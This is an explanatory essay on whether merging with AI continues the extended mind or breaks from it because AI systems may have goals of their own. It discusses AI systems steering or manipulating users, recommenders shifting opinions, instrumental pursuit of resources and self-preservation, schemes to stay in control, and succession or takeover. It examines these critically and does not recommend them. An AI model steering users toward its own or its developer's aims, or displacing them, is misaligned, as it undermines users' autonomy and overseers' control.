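# AI systems with their own goals and the claim that humans are already cyborgs

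## The argument that humans are already cyborgs, and the objection from goals

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the head can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in thinking. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) introduced its standard example, a fictional man called Otto, in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks in his notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. A woman called Inga hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too.

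Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory for it. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to describe Otto differently. His notebook does for him what memory does for her, so they think the entry was one of his beliefs before he looked it up, even though it was outside his body. They also imagine a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there instead. The two men have different beliefs about where the museum is only because their notebooks differ.

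Some people who welcome a close union with AI build on this case. They argue that if a notebook can be part of a person, so can a phone or an AI system, and that humans have therefore been cyborgs (part organism, part tool) for as long as they have had tools to think with. The usual reply is that a notebook has no goals, whereas an AI system may have its own.

Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, if a process outside the head helps a person with a task, and we would count it as thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of that person's thinking. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination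 takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to place it. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thought, and Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be any different. The player and the game form a coupled system, which is a person and an external resource that continually affect each other during a task.

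Gertler, a critic of the thesis, distinguishes two claims. The first is that processing outside the brain can be part of a person's mind, as when someone keeps a calculator clipped to her and uses it all the time. The second, which Gertler finds more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. A reader who doubts that Otto's belief lies outside his brain may still accept the first claim. That is enough to start the cyborg argument, since much of what people hand over to AI is processing.

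Not everything a person uses counts as part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers identify three features that make Otto's case clear, called the trust-and-glue conditions: he rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically believes what he finds there. They regard a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past, as open to dispute. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail on several counts unless a person was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. Another person, such as a spouse, could also meet the conditions.

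In discussing the trust condition, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, contrast Otto's attitude to his notebook with the scrutiny people give to a suspect news source. Otto doesn't verify the notebook's entries, and if he did, it would be less like a memory and more like a reference book. So the habit that makes the notebook part of Otto also leaves him open to manipulation by anyone who gets hold of it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what a tamperer had written, but leave the question open. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

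### The continuity argument

Clark's later book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) extends his thesis about minds to human nature. A short notice of the book in First Things, also titled *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, quotes his view that the human mind has reached beyond the "biological skinbag" since people first spoke, and that human brains are special in their readiness to form deep relationships with props and aids. On this view, even the most intimate mergers with technology would be expressions of human nature.

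According to the continuity argument, humans have always been partly made up of their tools, so joining with AI is more of the same.

1. Something outside the head is part of a person's mind if it does work that we would count as thinking if it went on inside the head, and if the person can reach it and trust it as Otto does his notebook.
2. Speech, writing and calculating aids have met that standard for a very long time. Tools are already parts of us.
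3. AI systems are the next items in this series. They are more responsive than a notebook and do more of the work, but the difference is one of degree.
4. So joining with AI is growth of the same kind as learning to write.
5. If a person survives each transfer of some thinking to the outside part, there is no point in the series at which the transfer turns into a loss, even when the outside part does nearly everything.
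6. So joining with AI, or being succeeded by what we join with, is no break.

The first two premises come almost directly from Clark and Chalmers. For the third, *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (Clark, 2000) describes a series of "mindware upgrades" that changed how human minds work: speech and counting, then written text and numerals, then printing, then digital formats. Clark adds that people have always adapted to their tools, but newer tools also adapt to people, continually and without being asked. He takes this as a reason to count them as *more* a part of the person, since the line between tool and user is less clear when each adapts to the other. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he applies this idea to current systems and again describes building hybrid thinking systems as basic to human nature.

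Premises 5 and 6 move from merger, a union of human and AI so close that the two count as one thinker, to AI succession, in which AI systems take over humanity's place. Clark doesn't make that move. In his 2003 book, he calls talk of a "post-human" future "a dangerous and mistaken image". He has also held that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" in extended thinking. The word "currently" leaves room for change, and *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, which quotes this passage, goes on to challenge the assumption that a biological organism must be at the centre at all. Still, someone can accept the first four premises without accepting the last two. Anyone who wants to reach the sixth has to defend the fifth separately, and the fifth relies on a kind of reasoning that is sometimes sound but often isn't, namely that if no single transfer is a loss, then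 all of them together are not a loss either.

### The objection from goals

The objection leaves premises 1 and 2 alone and goes after premise 3.

1. The past extensions of the mind had no aims. Speech, paper, slide rules and notebooks do not pursue anything.
2. A capable AI system may have goals of its own, meaning outcomes it pursues that are not simply the current wishes of the person using it.
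3. A person who joins with such a system on trust-and-glue terms consults it constantly and believes its output without checking.
4. An AI partner with goals of its own can therefore steer that person, manipulate them or replace them.
5. So the harmlessness of past extensions is no evidence that this one will be harmless, and the difference is not merely one of degree.

The verbs in the fourth premise need definitions. To steer a person is to change what they believe, want or do toward an aim that is not theirs. Manipulation is steering that bypasses the person's reasoning or relies on concealment. Replacement happens when the human part of a coupled system stops affecting what the system does. Steering and manipulation require an aim, but replacement does not, because people might stop contributing just because the machine is faster, even if it has no aim of displacing them. Goals are therefore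 more closely linked to harm in steering than in replacement, though a system with an interest in keeping control would make replacement more likely.

A variation on Otto illustrates the objection. Twin Otto goes to 51st Street by bad luck, because of a slip of the pen. Suppose instead that a firm rewrites Otto's notebook every night, and that a gallery on 51st Street pays the firm for each visitor. Otto still consults the notebook constantly, reaches it easily and believes it, so by the trust-and-glue conditions the false address is as much his belief as the true one was. But the firm's purpose now guides his walk, and since he can't see that purpose, this is manipulation. In this example the purpose belongs to the firm, and the notebook has none of its own. The worry about AI is that the partner itself could do the rewriting, and do it better as it learned Otto's habits.

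Someone who fully accepts the extended mind thesis can still raise this objection. If anything, the thesis makes the objection more serious, because the steering would then take place inside the person's own mind.

### What it takes to have a goal

The discussion so far has used "aim" and "goal" loosely. If having a goal means having conscious desires, the second premise of the objection depends on debates about machine consciousness that nobody is close to settling. A less demanding definition is enough. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one based only on behaviour, under which a system is goal-directed if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects. For example, a firm sets a price to maximise profit, and it would set a different price if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it. A rock that happens to be the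 perfect size to block a pipe does not have the goal of blocking it, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left, which is the evidence that it has a goal.

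A second intervention cuts the connection between where the mouse ends up and whether it eats. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to cheese. Position was an instrumental goal, something pursued because it helps with other goals. Kenton and colleagues give instrumental goals as one reason for wanting a test, since an AI system might pursue resources or its own preservation because these help with its other goals.

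Otto's notebook fails the test because the entry "53rd Street" would stay the same even if it stopped leading him to the museum.

A thermostat on its own fails too. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat passes when considered together with the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into simple systems, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The same applies to the notebook, because Otto wrote its entries for his own purposes and any aim behind them is his.

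The process behind a recommender, the software that selects posts or videos for a user, belongs to someone other than the user. One worry is that such a system may nudge people towards more extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. As a remedy, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the clicks the user actually makes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit that model to past data about users, as is common, then a change in how people respond to content changes the predicted clicks, and so changes what the system learns to recommend. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is the mark of goal-directed influence. They drew this conclusion from a causal diagram, not from measurements of a live service, and it might not hold if the user model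 were built another way. But it shows that a recommender can pass the test with respect to a person's opinions even when nobody set out to change them.

*Discovering Agents* does not cover AI agents such as a language model that can browse, write files and make purchases. The closest case it covers is a system trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding successful behaviour. The learned behaviour is frozen once training ends, so in general the system fails the test alone and passes only together with its training. Read strictly, this seems to apply to a language model too, since its internal settings are also fixed after training. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people adapt when suitably informed, and they remark how easy it is to tell a person in plain language that an action now has different consequences. A user can tell a language model in the same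 way. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train, then mentions halfway through that the site now charges for every search. A competent agent should search less, with no retraining. If it does, it passes the test by itself and within a single task, which neither the notebook nor the thermostat could do. How far current agents behave like this is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study related ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of how robust an agent's goal-directed behaviour is when its environment is changed in controlled ways and when its tasks have several goals.

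According to *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), measures in this tradition do not separate goal-directedness from capability. A system may fail to adapt because it has no goal, or because it has one but lacks the ability to pursue it. The test is also easy to pass. Kenton and colleagues discuss a stricter definition that requires, among other things, self-awareness, long-range planning and concern for large-scale effects. Steering requires goals only in the weak sense, as the recommender shows, but a system that schemes to stay in control would need goals in something much closer to the strict sense.

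The method also has trouble counting agents. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot that share exactly the same objective, it identifies only one agent. They treat this as an error and hope to fix it. The result is still suggestive for the cyborg debate, because a human and a machine with a single shared objective are roughly what advocates of merging humans with machines hope for.

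### Where an AI system's goals come from

An AI system can get a goal from the user's instruction. When someone asks for the cheapest train, the system's search is goal-directed, but the goal is the user's. In this respect the system is like Otto's notebook, whose entries are in his handwriting. When the instruction is broad, it is less clear whose goals the system is pursuing. A system told to "run my diary" may adopt intermediate goals, such as gaining wider access to the user's accounts, that the user never mentioned and might refuse.

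An AI system can also get a goal from its developer's design. A recommender maximises clicks because the company chose to reward them, not because the viewer asked it to. This makes blame harder to assign if the system counts as part of the user's mind. Clowes and colleagues give the example of Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies so thoroughly on an AI system to assess candidates that it meets the conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to favour some groups over others. If it is only a tool, the blame seems to fall on its developer. But if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and she seems responsible for them. A bias is not a goal, but a developer's goal could enter Janet's decisions in the same way.

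The remaining source of goals is training, which can give a system goals that nobody chose. Developers reward behaviour, and the system may end up pursuing something that merely went along with the rewarded behaviour. An assistant that people rate after each conversation might come to pursue their approval rather than their benefit, because the two mostly coincided in training. Kenton and colleagues warn more generally that goal-directed behaviour can go wrong outside the conditions its designers anticipated.

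The objection applies to AI systems with goals that come from their developers or arise as by-products of training, but not to a system that only carries out its user's current wishes. Discussions of the subject often go straight to by-products and describe a machine whose purposes nobody intended. The objection still stands if a sceptic finds that far-fetched, because a system can steer people just by serving its developer's ordinary commercial aims well. By-products of training matter for the more drastic claim that AI could displace people against the wishes of everyone involved, including its makers. To answer the whole objection, a defender of continuity has to address both sources of goals, which call for different remedies. Changing what companies choose to reward would remove the commercial goals but might leave the by-products untouched.

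People often call an AI partner without this problem "aligned", meaning that it pursues what the people it serves want or would endorse. The definition is useless until we specify which people. The click-maximising recommender may be perfectly aligned with the company that runs it but badly misaligned with the person watching. Even with a single user, what she asks for now may differ from what she would endorse after thinking about it, and an assistant that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. Coupling adds a further difficulty. The diagram of the recommender has separate variables for the person's opinion before and after the recommendation. A system could match her later wishes because it had produced them, and whether that counts as alignment with her depends on whether we judge it by her earlier or her later opinion.

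## The case for continuity: AI as the next layer of a person

A defender of continuity can accept that an AI partner would change what a person wants, because writing did that too. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, compares AI to writing in *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that before writing, people had no way to look back at their earlier thoughts, so they must have found it very hard to establish long causal chains, and logic must have been limited. Writing made new thoughts possible, and Ball calls it an early step in "the fusion of tool and toolmaker". Few people regret it or think that writing took them over. If AI resembles writing, we should expect it to change our beliefs and desires, and that change alone would not be evidence that something had gone wrong.

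### Better habits of trust

Clark gives the philosophical version of this view in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He thinks that remembering we are hybrid thinkers by nature will change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. He doesn't claim that every coupling is good, and he uses the term "extended cognitive hygiene" for forming the right ones and trusting them the right amount. Audible's *Ep. 14*, a podcast episode about the article, describes AI systems as becoming part of the process of thinking rather than just occasional tools.

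This gives Clark a reply to the objection from goals. People already think with the help of others who have goals of their own. A woman may rely on her husband to remember names and on her doctor to interpret a test, though both have aims that sometimes conflict with hers. She learns whom to trust about what instead of refusing help from everyone who has goals. An AI system would be one more partner to vet, and having goals would not make it a new kind of thing.

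The reply is good, but hygiene is harder with AI than with a notebook. She can't check every output and still treat the system as she treats her memory. She can instead vet the resource first and rely on it afterwards, which works if the resource stays the same, as Otto's notebook does. But an AI system may change overnight when its developer updates it, or over months as it adapts to her, and she may not notice either change.

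Checking can also miss the part of the output that the assistant's aim affects. Suppose she asks an assistant to compare loans and checks its arithmetic each time, and the arithmetic is always right. If the developer takes a commission from certain lenders, the commission affects which loans get onto the list, and she won't discover that by checking the sums. She needs to know what the assistant is for, which she can't learn from a long record of accuracy.

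Clark has also helped to apply the extended mind thesis to machines. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up information in an external store when it answers, rather than changing its internal parameters by retraining it on Clark's works. They ask whether this external memory makes Digital Andy an extended cognitive system. If it does, the language model is in Otto's position and Clark's writings are its notebook. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* goes further and treats human beings as the outside resource that extends a machine's thinking.

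These cases should worry anyone who takes comfort from the thesis. If a person and an AI form one thinking system, the thesis does not settle whether the AI extends the person or the person extends the AI. This question did not arise for Otto, because his notebook has no goals that he could serve. To answer it for an AI partner, we would have to ask whose goals the joint system serves.

### When a model of a person becomes part of the person

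In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, Zhao (2026) tries to specify when an AI system becomes part of someone's mind. At first the system only models how a person plans, writes or chooses. With enough interaction, Zhao argues, it can become part of how the person does these things. The argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mental process is whatever plays the right causal role, no matter what it is made of. It also relies on the hypothesis that any kind of thinking an AI can learn from a person's behaviour does not depend on anything that never shows up in behaviour. For the system to count as part of the person's mind, three conditions must hold together.

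- Bidirectional adaptation: the AI learns how this particular user makes decisions, the user comes to think in ways that depend on this particular AI, and each change depends on the other. Zhao proposes a minimum of six months. The formal measure is mutual information, *I*(*H*; *A*) > τ, which means that knowing the state of the AI must tell us more than some threshold amount about the state of the human, and vice versa.
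- Functional equivalence: the AI does the job about as well as the person does. Judges who don't know the source can't tell its output from hers, it copes with new cases, and its internal representations have a structure that matches the subject. For example, if people predict their own next-day scheduling decisions with 75% accuracy, and the permitted shortfall is 8%, the AI must reach 0.92 × 75% = 69%.
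- Causal coupling: changing the AI's state changes what the human does next, in a way specific to that human. In symbols, *P*(*H* at *t*+1 | do(*A* at *t* := *a*′)) ≠ *P*(*H* at *t*+1), where "do" means that someone sets the AI's state from outside.

None of these conditions concerns whose goals the system serves, and a system that steers its user can meet all three. Suppose a shopping assistant has spent a year learning a woman's taste. It chooses much as she would, and she now shops through it. Its maker then adjusts it to favour products that pay a commission, and her purchases shift. The maker has set the AI's state from outside, with a personalised effect on what she does, so under the third condition the maker's influence over her is evidence that the assistant is part of her mind.

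Zhao discusses a real arrangement with the same feature, in which some employers extract a worker's message history, procedures and decision logs, and load them into an agent that answers colleagues and approves requests on the worker's behalf. Zhao says this process satisfies all three conditions, but also ranks current versions as snapshots at the lowest levels of integration, where Zhao says the first condition fails. Either way, the employer decides what the agent is for. The employer could also dismiss the worker and keep the agent, which might give her reason to doubt that it is an extension of her own mind.

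Zhao warns that the agent becomes "an autonomous replica" if someone cuts the connection, and that gradual substitution may in practice amount to replacement. Zhao therefore recommends regularly testing how well people perform unaided and being open about how the system influences them. These safeguards are sensible, but a system without any of them could still meet the conditions for being part of a person.

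Zhao also challenges critics to name an observable property that separates a system meeting the three conditions from a genuine extension of the mind. The test for goals in Kenton and colleagues suggests one, which is whether the system behaves differently when what benefits the developer changes but the user's interests do not. Zhao could reply that a part of someone's mind may serve somebody else's goals. That may well be true, but then learning that an AI system is part of your mind should not reassure you.

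Zhao's account poses a problem for the continuity argument. Zhao sorts systems into five levels of integration, with notebooks at the bottom as mere storage, and counts a system as a component of a person's thinking only when the two adapt to each other. Clark and Chalmers built their case on a notebook. If Zhao is right and they are wrong, AI is one of the first extensions of the mind rather than the latest in a long series. It would qualify because it can adapt, an ability a system also needs to have goals in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, also find the older categories too narrow. They coin "midtended" for work with generative AI because it falls between what a person intends, directing it from within, and what she extends into an outside resource.

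### Merging as a defence against AI

Unlike Clark's view, Elon Musk's case for merging with AI starts from fear of it. Tim Urban reported the case in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), an essay on Neuralink, Musk's company for brain-computer interfaces. These devices read signals from the nervous system, write signals to it, or both. Musk describes a future AI as a "tertiary layer" of the brain. The first two layers are the limbic system, older structures involved in emotions and urges, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning and planning. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Urban.

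Urban supports this by appealing to continuity. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth's *Tim Urban*, he says that capabilities make someone a cyborg, whether they come from inside or outside the skull. With the writer Ramez Naam, he sketched four stages of access to online knowledge. At the first, a person asks a question and the answer appears as text in her mind's eye. At the second, she knows the answer a moment later, as if she had recalled it. At the third, she knows it at once and can't tell whether it came from her brain or the network. At the fourth, she understands a whole book as though she had read it.

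The third stage resembles Otto's notebook, except that the person has lost the last chance to check the source. Urban warns that a hacker could change someone's vote or identity without her knowing. Merging as Musk imagines it has the same drawback. He expects an argument with the AI to feel like an argument with oneself, and its solutions to feel like one's own. Urban grasped this idea one night, but by the next day the AI again seemed to him like something he would be talking to. If Musk is right about the feeling, a person who experienced the AI's suggestions as her own thoughts would lose one clue that somebody else's purpose lay behind them.

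Urban also distinguishes AI from earlier technology. He writes that earlier technology automatically belonged to us, but that a machine better at thinking than any human might not be content to serve as an extension. This is close to the objection from goals, though he raises it while making the case for merging. Musk thinks that a separate AI is more likely to turn on us, and that slow communication, such as typing with two thumbs, keeps it separate. Unlike Clark, who thinks the long partnership between people and tools is intact, Musk thinks it is about to fail. He proposes a faster connection to save it, which assumes that merging would itself bring the AI's goals into line with ours.

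Musk also makes a political argument. If billions of people each had an AI extension, no single person or company could easily dominate the rest, and decisions about the future would reflect what many people wanted. This is a reasonable argument for spreading power widely, but it depends on each extension doing what its human wants. A billion assistants that all served the same few firms would concentrate power while appearing to spread it. He claims only that greater bandwidth is "directionally correct", and grants that it would not solve every problem.

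### Altman's evidence and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues in *The Merge* (2017) that the merge is already under way. His evidence is that our phones "control us" and tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He adds that the algorithms pursue the goals their creators give them, and that he finds them very hard to resist.

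This is odd evidence for a hopeful conclusion. The tools in Clark's series made people better at pursuing their own ends, while Altman's examples are devices that steer people towards their makers' ends. If the merge began that way, continuing it means more steering. Phones are also useful to the people who carry them, but Altman doesn't rest his claim on their usefulness.

He welcomes the merge because he thinks two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He would rather have one team whose members all care about one another's well-being. He says the merge might be electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, but he doesn't explain how either would make the AI care about the person.

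Altman has since co-founded a company for the purpose, Merge Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), the firm is developing hardware that would let people control computers with their thoughts, and its first investors reportedly include Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell. OpenAI, which also invested, writes in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people gain a more direct way to "express intent", and gives the lab's mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience".

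In this description, the person has the intentions and the machine carries them out. Altman's 2017 essay also described the machine influencing the person. A brain-computer interface could allow that, since some interfaces can write signals to the brain as well as read them. OpenAI sells AI systems and is also funding a way to connect people to them, so it has a stake in both.

People may have little choice about merging with AI. Bloomberg reports that investors expect humans to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Ball says the difficulty of opting out worries him more than anything else about the merge. He expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't. He is sceptical of early regulation but thinks governments may eventually have to protect those who decline. Pressure to merge does not by itself refute the comparison with writing. Schools compel children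 to read, and hardly anyone regards that as a loss, but learning to read doesn't require children to accept a publisher's aims.

### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk's argument that a cleverer layer can serve a less clever one is better than his argument about how merging would feel. The cortex is far cleverer than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives, by working out where to find dinner, how to impress a date and how to avoid pain. It hasn't got rid of the limbic system, and people don't usually experience the two as rivals. As Urban notes, a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "My limbic system is hungry". Musk hopes that a closely integrated AI would serve the cortex in the same way, even if the AI were much cleverer.

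Human brains seem to be a counterexample to the belief that a more intelligent system must always end up controlling a less intelligent one. It is unclear why the cortex serves the limbic system, and whether the same reason would apply to AI.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav calls the comparison "leaky". Niplav says the limbic system is not best understood as an optimiser that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. An optimiser here is a system that searches for whatever best achieves its goal. This objection puts the AI in the place of the limbic system, whereas Musk puts it in the place of the cortex. The objection still holds if the roles are swapped, because the cortex isn't a rival optimiser that originated elsewhere with its own goals and later began to serve the limbic system.

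Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has an account of the brain that explains why. He thinks the cortex is largely a learning system, trained by signals from older circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits mark eating as good and injury as bad, and the cortex learns desires and plans to match. Byrnes doesn't divide the brain exactly where Musk does, since he counts some of what people call the limbic system as part of the learning machinery. But the important point for Musk's argument is that the cleverer part gets its training signal from the older one.

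If Byrnes is right, the cortex serves the older circuits because they train it, and a fast connection helps only by carrying the training signal. Current AI systems learn what to pursue mostly from their developers, before any particular user meets them. Even a fast connection between such a system and a user's cortex would join two systems that had learned their goals from different sources. For the AI to serve the user as the cortex serves the older circuits, the user's brain would have to train it. niplav considers a version of this in which a person with a brain-computer interface rates possible outcomes and the AI pursues those she rates highest. An AI might instead read her values directly from her brain, but niplav doubts that the brain stores final values separately from habits and means, in a form an AI could use.

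Even the brain's own arrangement isn't entirely reassuring, because the cortex can work against the older circuits it serves. It can overrule them when people diet, turn down their signals with appetite-suppressing drugs, or satisfy them with sugar-free sweeteners. An AI that treated a person the same way might weaken her objections instead of addressing them. The cortex also can't dispense with the older circuits, because it can't survive without the rest of the brain, whereas an AI running in a data centre doesn't depend on any one user in that way.

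The analogy therefore shows that a cleverer system can serve a simpler one, to a fair degree, when the simpler one trains it and the two live or die together. It doesn't support the idea that bandwidth alone would be enough.

### From merger to succession

Some writers extend the continuity argument from joining with AI to handing control to it. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, says the merger of humans and AI is already "a present reality", because language models learned from human writing and so reason in human concepts and reflect human values. He argues that companies now protect their AI systems, gather resources for them and improve them, and that the AI will gradually take on these tendencies itself as people delegate more of the work. He compares this to parents and children, and to a self-driving system that learns from a human driver until the driver's controls no longer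 do anything.

Estep doesn't regard the outcome as a defeat. He recommends merging as protection against extinction and irrelevance, but warns against expecting the resulting hybrid to look human or be more biological than computational. He would have us ask how the terms of succession can preserve what is best in humanity, rather than how to prevent a takeover.

Estep's argument uses "merger" in two senses. Musk's merger would join a particular person to an AI. The merger that Estep says has already happened includes people who have never used an AI system, because all it requires is that the models learned from human writing. In that sense, humanity merged with its libraries long ago. He does establish that AI systems descend from us in an important way, but descent doesn't guarantee that anybody survives or keeps a say in what happens. In his own example, the driver teaches the car and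 is then replaced by it, becoming a passenger.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten approaches the same conclusion by small steps, asking whether you would care about the future of a child you adopted, a child you built from electronic components, or a robot into which you had uploaded your mind. Someone who would care about the adopted child but not the built one needs to give a reason. This is a fair argument for caring about AI descendants, if they turn out to have lives that matter. But it is a poor argument for letting them replace us, because parents who love an adopted child don't think that the child is a continuation of themselves, or that its arrival is a reason for them to go.

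Others rely on the change being slow. In another passage from his essay, on organism.earth, Urban predicts that by the time the digital layer arrives, everyone will be used to the technology and find it normal. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes some comfort in thinking that gradual merging would look like humans evolving rather than AI replacing them, but concedes that over a long enough time the difference could seem trivial. Strad is right to concede this, and it weakens the reassurance. People get used to slow changes more easily, even when they are losing influence and not just gaining abilities.

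Altman distinguishes more clearly between merging with AI and being succeeded by it. He writes that we will be the first species to design its own descendants, and that we could either start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like.

The distinction may not last. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) anticipates cyborgs and other composite beings that fit neither the human nor the machine category, and calls for an ethics broad enough to include them. If such beings become common, the claim that machines have replaced humans may no longer have a clear meaning. We could still test whether the human part of any particular composite makes a difference by disconnecting that part for a week and seeing whether the rest behaves differently.

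## The case for a break: two agents coupled together compete for control

Licklider (1960), an early advocate of joining people to computers, hoped in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". His model was the fig tree and the one species of insect that pollinates it, whose larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. Neither can manage without the other, but they are still two organisms, and Licklider likewise did not think of the computer as an extension of the person.

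Licklider contrasted this with "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed. In older systems the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machinery extended his arm or his eye. The human was the only organism in the system, and everything else was there to help him. The continuity argument applies the same picture to AI. Licklider wanted humans and computers to be closely coupled, but he thought a computer able to take part in thinking would no longer fit that picture.

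He also described systems at the other extreme, where people did whatever nobody had managed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". Symbiosis was supposed to fall in between. His practical case for it drew on a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting ready to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Computers could do this preparation, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

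Licklider wrote that humans would set the goals, "of course, at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership between humans and computers first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

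He gave no reason why people should go on setting the goals after the interim. In his scheme, people set them because the computers of 1960 couldn't. The fig and its insect are safer, since each still needs the other. A computer that could choose goals and reach them alone would not need its human partner in the same way.

### Wiener's warning

Two months later, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a darker account in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular assumption that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what it was doing. His counterexample was draughts programs, which gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and adjusted the weights by reviewing past games.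 After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen the aim and the features but not the strategy, which he might not understand until after he had lost.

Wiener then argued that people want two incompatible things from an intelligent machine, as a slaveholder does from a slave. The slaveholder wants the slave to be clever enough to help him and also to obey him, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener suggested that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes.

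Wiener's argument is too strong as a matter of logic. The philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his cleverness gave him the means to act on them. A chess program can be far better at chess than its owner without dominating him. But a weaker version of the argument holds for broad tasks. The more an owner leaves to a clever assistant, the fewer decisions his instructions cover, and the harder it is for him to tell whether the assistant's choices suited him. He then depends on the assistant having the right goals.

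Wiener's other argument applies even to machines that don't rebel. He expected disaster wherever people couple "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" for a common purpose, if one of them has not fully communicated that purpose to the other. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's own example is a bottle factory whose program maximises output. The owner may go bankrupt, surrounded by unsold bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Because the program maximises output rather than what the owner wants, it has a goal of its own in the sense that matters for the objection, even though nobody designed it to oppose him.

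Speed makes both problems worse. Human control depends on feedback. A person acts, sees the result and corrects it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. An off switch doesn't help if the operator learns too late that she should have pressed it. Musk's faster connection between brain and machine might help if it carried enough information about what the AI was doing, but it would not make the human's and the AI's purposes any more alike.

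### Oliveira's condition of maintainability

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, brings together Wiener's article and the extended mind thesis, which Clark and Chalmers published 38 years later. He also draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned in 2019 that when a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals, the machine will achieve its own. Oliveira challenges the assumption that machines will pursue our goals in the way we meant. He cites an experiment by David Ha, in which a learning system could redesign the body of a simulated two-legged robot that had to get from one point to another. Without further constraints, the system produced a robot so tall that it could reach the finish by falling over.

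Oliveira's most useful point is that an AI system, unlike a phone book, is active and may change a person's preferences and beliefs after she starts to rely on it. The person can judge at the start whether the system meets the trust-and-glue conditions, but any later judgement about whether to keep it will come from someone it has already influenced.

For example, a woman might choose a news assistant in January because it gives her both sides of every dispute. It learns that she reads more when it gives her one side, so it starts doing that. By December she thinks balance is cowardice. She reviews the assistant honestly, finds it more trustworthy than ever and keeps it. Otto's notebook might give him the wrong address, but it wouldn't gradually change his standard for judging notebooks.

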